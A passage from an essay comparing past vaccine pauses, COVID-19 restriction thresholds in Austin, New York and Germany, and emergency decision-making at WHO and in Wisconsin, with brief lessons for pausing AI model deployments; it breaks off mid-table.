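The first pause began on 12 October, the day after three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic. The local coroner suggested that a bad batch of vaccine might have caused the deaths. The county suspended vaccination, and nine states followed. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Starting and Stopping*, Millar then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 could be expected to die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after an injection. Laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine, and by 14 October the county and five of the states had announced that they would resume. Neustadt and Fineberg think CDC should have given out such figures before the campaign, because a cluster of deaths like this was predictable.

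The second pause concerned Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. A health official in Minnesota reported a case in a vaccinated person in November, but CDC showed no interest until more cases appeared. On 13 December, the outside experts Sencer consulted thought the programme should continue. By 14 December, officials knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in vaccinated people. On 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, Sencer and the experts recommended a one-month suspension to investigate.

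Sencer telephoned Theodore Cooper, the senior health official above him, who was having lunch at the White House. Cooper spoke to the health secretary and a presidential aide, rang the polio scientist Jonas Salk in Paris, and then went to see Ford, who agreed to the suspension. Cooper announced it that afternoon, citing public safety, credibility and good medical practice. Another, practical reason was that doctors had to get patients' informed consent and could not describe a risk that nobody had measured. Sencer and Millar say that if swine flu had been spreading, the benefit of vaccination would clearly have outweighed the danger.

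The mass campaign never resumed. In February 1977 a new health secretary allowed some flu vaccination of high-risk people and dismissed Sencer. Early data had suggested that Guillain-Barré was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, estimates about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* reports that later studies of other flu vaccines mostly gave results consistent with chance. The risk detected in 1976 was therefore probably real but small, and stopping was reasonable mainly because there was no disease to protect people from.

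### RotaShield

RotaShield, which the United States licensed in August 1998, protected infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Trials before licensing had recorded five cases of *intussusception*, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, among about 10,000 vaccinated infants. CBS News reported in *Warning On Infant Vaccine* that this was not significantly more than among infants who received a placebo. The cases still led the manufacturer to list the condition as a possible side effect, and led officials to add a search term for it to the national reporting system before any infant outside a trial received a dose, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

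By 7 July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the system had received 15 reports of the condition. These reports alone were weak evidence that the vaccine was the cause, because some infants develop the condition anyway. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives the normal rate as 18 to 56 cases a year per 100,000 infants. At that rate, between 5 and 16 infants would have developed it by coincidence within a week of a dose. But doctors do not report every case, so the true number was probably higher than 15.

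Officials also had early results from a study comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants. CDC reported that the condition was 3.7 times as common in the three weeks after a dose, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 19 times. A result that weak would not have crossed any of the boundaries in the table above.

CDC nevertheless recommended on 16 July that doctors suspend the vaccine, and the manufacturer voluntarily stopped distributing it. The pause was to last until November, and CDC was to collect data and determine by then whether the vaccine raised the risk. Rotavirus is seasonal, and CDC noted at the time that the season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so American infants lost little protection by waiting.

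By mid-October there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. On 22 October, only 14 weeks after the pause began, CDC's advisory committee concluded that the risk was real and withdrew its recommendation. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

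The pause worked well, but the permanent withdrawal is harder to judge. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States and between 352,000 and 592,000 worldwide, mostly in poor countries, where a one in 10,000 risk of a treatable condition might have been worth taking. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* says the withdrawal delayed efforts to control rotavirus around the world. *Group A rotavirus gastroenteritis* reports that some later studies linked the danger to a first dose at 90 days of age or older. Restricting the vaccine by age might therefore have kept it in use. The two vaccines that replaced it had to go through large safety trials. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that they also carry a risk in some countries, but only one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants.

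### AstraZeneca in Europe

By 10 March 2021, the European Medicines Agency knew of 30 cases of blood clots among about five million people who had received the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. The agency said this was no more than expected in the general population, and WHO recommended continuing to use the vaccine. But national governments make their own decisions about vaccination, and 17 European Union members had suspended the vaccine by 16 March, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Ministers described the suspensions as a precaution.

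On 18 March the agency completed its review and announced that the benefits outweighed the risks. Most countries resumed using the vaccine within days, so the typical pause lasted about a week. The review was in effect their exit condition. Denmark and Norway never resumed, and 12 other countries limited the vaccine to older people from April or earlier.

The agency's first comparison with the general population was reassuring partly because it covered blood clots of all kinds. The lasting concern was a very rare syndrome that combines clots with a low level of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. A few cases of it can go unnoticed in a count of all clots. The event definition matters here too, because a background rate is only useful if it is for the event of concern.

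### Johnson & Johnson in the United States

American officials could draw on this experience when similar cases appeared after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. On 13 April 2021, the CDC and the US medicines regulator, the FDA, recommended a pause because of six cases after more than 6.8 million doses (CDC and FDA, 2021). All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 with low platelets and a clot in the veins that drain the brain. Their symptoms had started 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

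The agencies wanted CDC's advisory committee to review the cases, and they wanted time to warn doctors. Doctors usually treat clots with the drug heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients. Even a short pause was useful, whether or not the vaccine turned out to be the cause, because doctors who knew about the condition could avoid making it worse.

The committee met the next day without reaching a decision and scheduled another meeting for 23 April. Vaccination resumed before the end of the month. The agencies only partly succeeded in spreading the warning. In surveys described in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, 66 per cent of adults knew about the pause, and 44 per cent of those named blood clots as the reason without prompting. About a fifth of the 30 respondents who had the vaccine after the pause said nobody had told them about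 the risk.

### What the 2021 pauses did to confidence

Many experts warned at the time that pausing a vaccine during a pandemic would frighten people away from all vaccines. This can be tested because some European countries did not pause. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused and resumed with 9 that never paused, over 15 weeks. They used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares how much vaccination changed in each group after the pause, and adjusted for how much vaccine each country received.

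Researchers found that, in the countries that paused, first doses of any COVID-19 vaccine were 0.52 per cent lower, full vaccination was 1.49 per cent lower, and first doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine were 0.56 per cent higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. The two groups of countries had followed similar trends before the pause.

The study covered only 28 countries, too few to detect a modest effect, and its figures are compatible with a fall in first doses of perhaps six percentage points. People in the nine other countries had also heard about the suspensions, which would make the two groups look more alike. Where vaccine was scarce, doses that some people refused may have gone to others.

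Surveys measure attitudes more directly. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* tracked opinion weekly and found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the AstraZeneca suspension, but the effect then mostly faded. Jain and Lorgelly cite a YouGov poll of about 8,000 people in seven countries that week, in which more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier polls. But the poll cannot separate the effect of the pause from that of the news about blood clots, which people would have heard even without a pause.

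In the American surveys, hesitancy among unvaccinated people was rising before the Johnson & Johnson pause, kept rising during it and levelled off afterwards. These surveys had no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened without a pause. The evidence suggests that a short, well-explained pause briefly lowers confidence but does not cause a large fall in vaccination. There is little evidence here about long pauses. The case against pausing because it would damage public confidence is therefore weakly supported, at least when the pause is likely to last a week or two.

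### Applying this to AI

Health officials could judge a few reports quickly because they knew roughly how many people fall ill anyway. Millar could explain the Pittsburgh deaths within days, and CDC could compare the cases among RotaShield recipients with a normal rate. AI incidents rarely have such a baseline. If twenty users of a chatbot harm themselves, the company needs to know how many similar people would have done so without it, which usually nobody knows. Perez's collection of incidents, for example, includes no comparable group of people who did not use the systems.

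A company can sometimes create the comparison itself by giving a new model to a random share of its users, leaving the rest on the old one, and asking an independent committee to compare the rates of serious alerts. As in a clinical trial, repeated looks at the data would be a problem. Monitoring software may check every minute, so an uncorrected test would eventually raise a false alarm. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary requires a planned final amount of data, but a released model has no planned end. For very rare and very severe harms, no such comparison could produce an answer in time, and the company would have to act on a few cases, as CDC did with RotaShield.

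The questions that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to ask do not require a baseline. Before releasing a model, a company can write down which findings would make it pause and which harms its staff should look for. It can also treat training a model and releasing it as separate decisions, each with its own conditions. But an unreleased model is riskier to store than a vaccine in a refrigerator because of the risks of theft and internal use.

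A low rate of harm so far is also less reassuring for an AI model than for a vaccine. The risk of a reaction to a vaccine stays roughly the same from one dose to the next, unless the vaccine or the people receiving it change. But the risk from a released model can rise suddenly if somebody publishes a way around its safeguards, even if the first ten million conversations were harmless.

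## What do the pre-set thresholds of the COVID-19 pandemic show?

Health officials decided most vaccine pauses case by case, but several governments that restricted whole cities during COVID-19 published in advance the numerical thresholds at which restrictions would start or end. Outsiders can therefore check whether officials followed the thresholds, and sometimes whether the thresholds suited their purpose.

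### Austin's hospital trigger

In spring 2020, the mayor of Austin, Texas, and the head of the county government asked researchers when the city should lock down again after reopening on 1 May. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) calculated the answer from the stated goal of spending as few days as possible in lockdown without exceeding the local hospitals' capacity for COVID-19 patients. They put that capacity at about 3,240 beds.

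They simulated the epidemic with the city switching between two states. In lockdown the virus spread 90 per cent less than it had before schools closed in March, and in the relaxed state it spread 40 per cent less. They then searched for the trigger that gave the fewest days of lockdown while keeping hospitals within capacity. The rule uses the number of new COVID-19 patients admitted to hospital each day, averaged over seven days:

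- Lockdown starts when the average rises above 80, or above 215 after 30 September 2020.
- Lockdown ends when the average has fallen below the same figure and COVID-19 patients fill less than 60 per cent of the available beds.

The later figure could be higher, probably because so many people would have had the virus by then that the next wave would subside without a lockdown. The condition about beds guards against reopening while hospitals are still fairly full. Duque and colleagues preferred admissions to confirmed cases, which depend on how many people get tested, and to deaths, which come weeks after infection.

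They compared the rule with two extremes, counting from the first lockdown in March 2020 to September 2021.

| Policy | Days of lockdown | Projected deaths | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent lockdown | 555 | 81 | No second wave |
| Lockdown when the trigger fires | 135 | 2,929 | Within capacity |
| No lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957, plus deaths from lack of care | 80 per cent over capacity |

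Compared with no further lockdown, the trigger prevents hardly any deaths, not counting those caused by overcrowded hospitals, which Duque and colleagues did not estimate. They say they did not design the strategy to minimise deaths. The calculation was still valuable, because a plausible round number such as 50 admissions would also have protected the hospitals, but with more than 150 extra days of lockdown.

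The figures depend on the optimistic assumption that elderly and other vulnerable people would cut their risk of infection by 95 per cent. If they cut it by only 80 per cent, the trigger would have to be 30 admissions at first and 110 later. The city would then spend about 346 days in lockdown, and about 6,500 people would die.

Austin introduced a fuller version with four stages, from blue to red, on 13 May 2020. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system's designers then changed its goal. Hospitals had estimated in June that they could take 1,500 COVID-19 patients, but only 331 in intensive care, and the intensive care beds would probably run out first. The designers therefore aimed to protect those beds, while still tracking admissions and using the same kinds of restrictions. This lowered the trigger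 for the red stage from 200 admissions a day to 120. In the paper's simulations, the city would have had a 20 per cent chance of running out of intensive care beds under the old goal.

In October, hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity to 200 beds because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The designers concluded that the orange and red triggers should be lower again. City officials feared that announcing this immediately would undermine public trust, so they waited until admissions began to rise. Changing the triggers was right, since the old ones no longer served the goal. Delaying the announcement is harder to defend, because people were meanwhile planning around triggers that officials no longer intended to use.

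The red stage lasted from 23 December 2020 to 9 February 2021. The number of patients in intensive care peaked at just under 200 on 12 January. By late March, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in Houston's county. The Austin area also spent fewer days under the state's winter restrictions on businesses and non-urgent surgery than any other part of Texas.

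These results are encouraging, but the people reporting them designed the system, and the city's mayor is a co-author. The comparison of death rates doesn't adjust for differences in age, income or work. Yang and colleagues also simulated how other places' triggers would have worked in Austin. With France's triggers, Austin would have had a 38 per cent chance of running out of intensive care beds, compared with 2.7 per cent with its own. Triggers from a Harvard institute were safe but typically required 42 days in the red stage instead of 14. The simulations favoured Austin's triggers, because the designers had chosen them with the same model and for the same goal.

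### New York's school closure rule

On 31 July 2020, New York City's mayor, Bill de Blasio, announced that schools could open only if fewer than 3 per cent of coronavirus tests in the city were positive, averaged over seven days. They would close again if the rate reached 3 per cent. Before the city closed its schools, the journalist David Zweig questioned where the number had come from and what science supported it. New York's governor had set the threshold at 9 per cent for schools across the state, and Iowa's had set it at 15 per cent. EdSurge (2020) reported that school districts were choosing their own triggers because they had no federal guidance.

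The rate reached 3 per cent on 18 November, and the schools closed the next day. Sawchuk (2020) reported in *New York City Shutters Schools After COVID-19 Rate Crosses Benchmark* that more than a million students would have to learn from home, and that it was unclear when they could return. De Blasio had not settled the conditions for reopening. Shortly before the closure, he was still discussing with the state "how quickly we come back, and what it will take", according to ABC7 New York.

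City and state officials disagreed about whether the rate had reached 3 per cent. The New York Times' *New York City Hit a 3% Positive Test Rate. Or Did It?* (2020) explained that the answer depended partly on which tests people took. If 1,000 people take the more sensitive PCR test and 30 are positive, the rate is 3 per cent. If half of them instead take a quicker antigen test, which misses some infections, perhaps only 25 will be positive. The rate is then 2.5 per cent and the schools stay open, although just as many people have the virus. An AI company that pauses a deployment when a model gives dangerous answers in a certain share of tests has the same problem, because it can change the share by changing the mix of tests.

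The rule also used a citywide rate to decide whether to close schools. Only 0.19 per cent of tests in the schools had been positive, according to West Side Rag (2020), a local news site. This figure is not directly comparable with the city's, because people often seek a test when they feel ill, whereas schools also tested people who felt well. But it gave parents good reason to doubt that closing schools was urgent. Some also objected that schools would close in neighbourhoods where the rate was below 2 per cent.

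Critics also complained that restaurants and gyms stayed open. In announcing the closure, de Blasio called it a precaution and said the city had to fight back the second wave. The rate inside schools was the better measure if the aim was to protect students and teachers, and closing schools alone was a weak way to slow the wave. The modelling behind Austin's first lockdown, in *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*, had suggested that school closures alone would hardly change the course of the epidemic.

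De Blasio abandoned the 3 per cent rule on 29 November, after eleven days. Primary schools began to reopen on 7 December with weekly testing, although the city's rate was still above 3 per cent. The new policy relied on evidence from the schools themselves, which addressed the main objection to the old one. He had closed the schools promptly when the rate reached his threshold, but he had no good argument for keeping them shut once people asked what the threshold was meant to achieve.

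### Germany's emergency brake

Germany tried the same threshold twice, first as a political agreement and then as a law. On 3 March 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed on steps for reopening, with an "emergency brake" that would reverse them wherever weekly new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 people.

The states had to apply the brake themselves, and several did not. DW's *German states must do more to fight virus, Merkel says* reported that Saarland planned to reopen sports and entertainment venues after Easter. By 28 March the national rate was 130. According to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, Merkel complained on television that the brake "is not respected everywhere" and threatened to consider nationwide measures.

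Parliament made the brake a federal law in April. If a city or district stayed above a threshold for three days in a row, the brake automatically took effect there two days later. Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf* (2021) set out the higher steps for residents of that city.

| Weekly infections per 100,000 people | Main restrictions |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | A household could meet only one other person, and most people had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. |
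| Above 150 | Most shops could only hand over goods that customers had ordered |
| Above 165 | Schools taught remotely |

The restrictions tied to the threshold of 100 ended two days after a district had stayed below it for five working days in a row. Requiring more days to leave the restrictions than to enter them made districts less likely to switch back and forth. The whole scheme expired on 30 June, whatever the infection rate. It therefore had a trigger, an exit condition and a default action that did not depend on any local leader's willingness to act.

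The exit condition soon became relevant in the state of Baden-Württemberg. On 12 May, 32 of its 44 districts were above 100, according to the Sozialministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Lagebericht COVID-19* (2021). Eight days later, only seven districts were above 100.

Several groups of citizens and politicians challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints in November, and *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021) gives its reasons. The court accepted that parliament could write restrictions that applied without an official's decision in each case. It also found that the law had a legitimate goal, which was to protect life and health by slowing the virus before it overwhelmed hospitals. The law's short duration, local application and exceptions counted in its favour. The court added that governments may consider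 extensive curfews only in extreme danger.

The court held that parliament needs only a tenable assessment of the evidence when knowledge is uncertain and the danger is serious. It did not decide that 100 was the best threshold, or that infections were the best thing to measure. The ruling supports setting automatic triggers under uncertainty, but it is weak evidence that this particular trigger was a good one.

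By the time the judges announced their decision, some regions had more than 1,000 weekly infections per 100,000 people, according to Lex-Atlas: Covid-19 (2021), a project that follows pandemic law. That was ten times the level that had brought curfews in April, but politicians were reluctant to order another national lockdown. Many more people had been vaccinated by then, so the same number of infections put fewer people in hospital. The threshold of 100 infections would have needed recalculating even if the goal of protecting hospitals had stayed the same.

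### Did the German brake work?

Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, compared how fast infections grew in each German state in three periods: before Easter, from late March to 24 April, and in the three weeks after the federal emergency brake took effect. Growth slowed between late March and 24 April, especially in states with strict limits on meeting people. After the brake took effect, infections fell steeply in all states, and the differences between states largely disappeared. Hamburg was an exception, with no significant extra improvement after the brake. It had introduced strict limits and a curfew three weeks earlier, so the law changed little there.

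Schuppert and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the brake. The fall was clear among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had yet benefited from vaccines, and the spring was cold, so warm weather is an unlikely explanation.

Statisticians in Munich were more doubtful. Berger, Gauß and colleagues (2021) found in *CODAG Bericht Nr. 16* that R, the average number of people each infected person passes the virus to, began falling in mid-April, before the brake. They concluded that the restrictions may have helped but could not have been the only cause of the fall. Another group of German modellers, COVID-Simulator (2021), estimated that R was already slightly below 1 on 21 April, so infections were no longer growing. By early June the group saw a positive effect from the brake, but also a growing effect from vaccination.

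These findings are compatible. The wave was probably turning before the law took effect, and the law probably made the fall steeper, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The evidence on the curfews is weaker. *Measuring the effects of COVID-19-related night curfews* (2022) compared counties in the state of Hesse whose restrictions differed only in whether they included a curfew, and found no statistically significant effect. Apel, Rohde and Marcus, who studied Hamburg's curfew, describe the wider research on curfews as mixed.

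Berger and colleagues also criticised the measure that triggered the brake. When employers had to start offering staff two tests a week on 20 April, recorded workplace infections jumped, then fell as testing identified infected people before they could infect others. More thorough testing could therefore trigger a district's brake sooner. Berger and colleagues recommended considering R as well, because it depends much less on testing. But R alone would be a poor trigger, because it can be high when very few people have the virus.

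### Flattening the curve and elimination

Austin and Germany both wanted to *flatten the curve*, which means slowing infections enough for hospitals to cope. This goal allows some spread, so restrictions can start when a surge threatens the hospitals and end while people are still catching the virus. *Elimination* means stopping all spread inside a country, so the trigger has to be close to zero cases, and the exit condition is a long enough period with no new local cases. In August 2021, New Zealand, which was pursuing elimination, locked down the whole country after finding one case in the community, which would not have triggered restrictions in Austin or Germany.

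Austin's permanent lockdown scenario gives a rough idea of how a stricter goal might affect deaths and lockdown days. It had 81 projected deaths instead of 2,929, but 420 more days of lockdown. These figures probably overstate the lockdown days needed for elimination, because a country that eliminates the virus can lift most restrictions at home, as New Zealand did for long periods. They also leave out the burden of closing borders, which a single American city could not have done.

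A restriction can also outlast its goal. New Zealand's government began to give up its goal of eliminating the virus in October 2021, while Auckland, the country's largest city, was in lockdown. The lockdown was gradually relaxed but lasted about two more months. Zero cases no longer made sense as an exit condition, so the government tied reopening to vaccination rates instead. Austin's designers made a smaller change of goal, from protecting all hospital beds to protecting intensive care, but they recalculated the triggers before the next surge. Modellers at TU Berlin (2023) later recommended that governments disclose and, as far as possible, justify their central goals and planned measures in a future pandemic.

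An AI company has to make a similar choice for each kind of harm, because a single threshold would be too lax for the most serious harms or too strict for minor ones. If its goal is that no user ever gets working instructions for a biological weapon, one confirmed case should trigger a restriction, which should stay in place until there is evidence that the way the user got them no longer works. For a common, less serious harm, such as bad advice about spreadsheets, the company can accept a certain rate and act when the rate rises.

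### Two readings of the record

One reading is that thresholds made governments faster and more predictable. New York closed its schools the day after reaching its threshold, which families had known since July. Germany offers better evidence, because states ignored a threshold of 100 in March but could not once a law made it automatic. Another reading is that governments chose thresholds badly and then dropped them. New York's rule fits this reading, because it relied on a citywide test rate, served no clear goal and was dropped by the city eleven days after it was triggered.

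Both readings are partly right. A threshold can make officials act promptly without making the action sensible. Austin's was the best designed of the three because its designers could explain how each number served the goal and recalculate it when conditions changed. Germany's had a clear goal but a doubtful measure, and it lasted until its planned expiry. Three places can suggest a pattern at most. Hamburg also shows that a government can act early without waiting for an automatic rule.

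Observational studies can only partly separate these explanations. Public records show fairly reliably whether officials followed a threshold. The effect of the restrictions is much harder to measure, because thresholds take effect when infections are high, and people also become more careful then on their own. Vaccination, holidays and testing changed in the same weeks. Comparing German districts just above the threshold of 100 with similar ones just below it would remove some of these differences, but it would measure the effect of the restrictions, not of announcing the threshold in advance. To measure the effect of the announcement, researchers would need to compare similar places that imposed the same restrictions, some under a published threshold and others by decisions made at the time. None of the studies of Austin or Germany makes this comparison.

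## Who should decide in an emergency, and what happens when that is unclear?

People still had to act on the thresholds that governments set during COVID-19, as Germany's first emergency brake showed. An organisation that has written a good trigger also has to decide who acts when it is met, and who may act in situations that no trigger covers.

### Four roles

In an emergency, somebody raises an alarm, somebody advises, somebody decides, and somebody more senior may override the decision. Organisations often confuse these roles because one person may fill several of them, or because people treat a respected adviser's advice as an order.

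| Role | What the person may do | What the time limit sets |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | Report a possible danger to someone who must answer | How soon that person must answer |
| Advising | Recommend a pause, or recommend against one | When the decider goes ahead without the advice |
| Deciding | Order a pause or restriction, or refuse to | When the default action takes effect |
| Overriding | Set aside the decision or the advice | When it is too late to step in and the decision stands |

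Anyone should be able to raise an alarm, so the person to name for that step is the one who must receive it. The other roles need named holders because the members of a group such as "senior leadership" can spend a long time waiting for one another to speak first. A deputy needs the same power as the person they replace, since a deputy who must phone that person for approval cannot act while they are on a plane. The 1976 swine flu suspension was approved in an afternoon, but everyone who had to approve it happened to be reachable.

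Without time limits, each role can delay the next. Advisers can keep asking for more data, and a senior official can leave a decision unconfirmed without openly overriding it.

### The Incident Command System

American emergency services have a standard way of assigning authority, called the Incident Command System. California's firefighting agencies developed it after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies struggled to work together. Since the mid-2000s, the federal government has required recipients of emergency preparedness grants to use it.

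One person, the incident commander, runs the response. The first qualified person to arrive takes command, even if they are junior. A more senior officer who arrives later does not take over automatically. Before any handover, the two review what has happened, the plan and where each crew is. They then announce who is in command and from what time. Everyone else has one supervisor each, and a supervisor normally manages three to seven people. If several agencies share legal responsibility, their commanders can work jointly from one plan.

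The official legally responsible for the area gives the commander authority, often in a written delegation that sets limits. That official can still override the commander, but the commander doesn't need permission for each step. The commander also has a safety officer, who mostly advises but may stop an unsafe act immediately. This is a useful model for pausing an AI deployment, because it gives an adviser a narrow power to stop unsafe acts without putting the adviser in charge of everything else.

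Bigley and Roberts (2001), who studied a large Californian fire department, found that the Incident Command System was more flexible than its organisation chart suggests. Commanders added and removed parts of the structure as a fire changed, and let people with the right expertise take decisions above their rank. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Buck, Trainor and Aguirre were more sceptical, concluding that the system works best when the responders already belong to one community, their tasks are routine and few outsiders are improvising alongside them. It works less well in a large disaster that brings together strangers with different ideas of what the job is.

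Both are case studies, so they cannot show how the same emergencies would have gone under another system. Their findings suggest that naming a commander is not enough. A company that has never practised a pause would probably respond more like the group of strangers than the fire department, even if its chart is clear.

### How WHO declares an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether to declare an international emergency, with advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through international spread, and require a coordinated international response. WHO consults the affected country, but if they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can decide anyway, according to *Study on major legal issues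 and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations*.

WHO published its notification of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa on 23 March 2014, but its emergency committee did not meet until 6 August. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Congo ebola outbreak declared a global health emergency* (2019), nearly 1,000 people had died by the time WHO declared an emergency, and internal documents later showed that it had held back partly for fear of angering the countries involved.

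An emergency committee can meet quickly once it is called. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* describes how the first Emergency Committee met by teleconference in April 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. The delay in 2014 came before anyone convened the committee. Only the Director-General could do that, and no deadline forced the decision.

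A committee can also delay an emergency declaration. The WHO emergency committee declined three times to recommend one for the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. At its third meeting, in June 2019, it called the event extraordinary, acknowledged that the disease had reached Uganda and asked other countries for more money, but said that not all the criteria for an emergency were met. WHO declared an emergency in July, after more than 1,600 deaths.

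Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency*, examined all 66 committee statements on the nine events considered by then. They checked which of the three criteria for an emergency each statement relied on. For Zika in 2016, the committee recommended declaring an emergency without mentioning the risk of international spread or the need for a coordinated response. For yellow fever the same year, it found a risk to other countries and a need for more international support, but did not recommend declaring an emergency. It never described MERS, a new and deadly coronavirus, as extraordinary, although it counted ignorance about a virus as a reason for declaring emergencies over swine flu and Zika.

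Mullen and colleagues read only the official statements, so the committees may have reasoned more consistently in private, but that would not help a country predict the next declaration. Mullen and colleagues recommend that committees include a legal expert and address every criterion in writing, with the evidence for and against. Committee statements have become more detailed since COVID-19, but some inconsistency remains.

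The Director-General can act without the committee's support. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee's members opposed it. On 17 May 2026 he declared one over Ebola in Congo and Uganda before the committee had met. allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* reports that he told the World Health Assembly that no Director-General had done this before, and that he had consulted both countries' health ministers. The committee met two days later to advise on what countries should do.

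WHO declared this emergency much faster than the one in 2014. The day before the declaration, officials knew of 8 confirmed cases in Congo, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths (TimesLIVE, *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern*, 2026). Yet by 17 November, WHO (2026) had reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The outbreak was in a war zone, no vaccine was approved for that type of Ebola, and the United States had left WHO in January. The epidemic might have been even worse if the declaration had come later, but a declaration is only a signal, and the people who have to respond to it may lack the means.

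### The "pandemic emergency" level

In January 2020, the committee was almost evenly split over COVID-19 and said it was too early to declare an emergency. WHO declared one a week later. The Director-General and others complained that the decision was harder because there was no alert level below an emergency, and several countries proposed adding one.

When countries amended the regulations in 2024, they rejected the intermediate "amber" alert and added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies only to infectious diseases that already meet the criteria for an ordinary international emergency. The amendments took effect in September 2025, and the May 2026 declaration classed the Ebola outbreak as an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

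In *To tier or not to tier*, Zhang and Guo (2025) defend this choice. WHO already publishes warnings about events that fall short of an emergency, and a 2021 review concluded that a formal amber alert would not have made countries act. Most countries did sharply increase their efforts once WHO used the word "pandemic" in March 2020, even though the word then had no legal force under the regulations. WHO must now work to remove barriers to getting medicines and vaccines during any emergency, and the new level, a pandemic emergency, is also meant to trigger parts of a separate Pandemic Agreement once that is in force.

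Their case against an intermediate level is strong for a warning that nobody has to act on, but weaker when the intermediate step is itself an action. If a company cuts off one feature of an AI model, the risk falls whether or not anyone else responds, so a restriction can be worth having even though an amber alert may not be.

### Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm

On 12 March 2020 Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, declared a health emergency, which under state law could last 60 days. Andrea Palm, who ran the state's health department, ordered people to stay at home from late March, citing the governor's direction as well as her department's powers. On 16 April she issued a new order that relied on her department's powers alone and was to last until 26 May. It closed businesses she had not listed as essential and banned most travel and gatherings. People who broke it faced up to 30 days in jail.

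The legislature sued, and on 13 May the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck the order down four to three, leaving only the school closures in place. The majority in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020) held that an order binding everyone in the state was a "rule", and that Palm had not followed the procedure for making one. It also held that confining people to their homes, forbidding travel and closing businesses went beyond what the statute allowed. It did not decide whether staying at home was good policy.

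Palm's lawyers had a reasonable case. The statute let her department issue orders and take "all emergency measures necessary" against infectious disease. The lawyers argued that an order for a single epidemic was not a general rule, and three judges dissented from the ruling against her. But Palm could have protected the order from this dispute by starting an emergency rule in March, while the governor's emergency was in force. According to Henning and Grosz (2020), in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, an emergency rule takes at least about two weeks. The majority pointed out that 60 days was more than enough time.

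The court also objected to how the restrictions would end. Palm had published "gating criteria" that the state had to meet before it reopened. The majority noted that she had written the criteria herself and would judge whether the state had met them, so her own judgement was the only limit on her power. An exit condition is more credible if someone other than the person who ordered the pause has agreed to it.

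The legislature had asked the court to delay the effect of its ruling so that the department could make a proper rule, but the court ended the order at once. Local authorities rushed to issue their own orders, leaving businesses unsure how to operate, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins described. Dane County, which includes the state capital, readopted Palm's order almost word for word, according to Axley's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Invalidates Safer at Home Order*. The state's order would have expired 13 days later anyway, so the ruling's effect on who could issue the next order mattered more than its effect on this one.

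Legislators elsewhere also tried to narrow emergency powers. *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* counted 1,531 bills on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022. Of these, 191 became law, including 65 that reduced emergency authority and 17 that expanded it. By the end of that period, 21 states had new limits on orders by governors or state health officials, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2022).

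The researchers warn that such laws could slow the response to the next epidemic, but they counted the laws without measuring their effects. The laws also vary. Some make an emergency order expire unless the legislature renews it, which leaves officials free to act in the first weeks. Thirty laws in 12 states stopped local governments from using particular measures, such as requiring masks, which removes those options however bad the next epidemic is.

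### Advice and decisions in the British government

The UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments faced the same virus, but their leadership was organised differently. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes how each made decisions and what each did when infections rose again in autumn 2020.

| Government | Who decided | Autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
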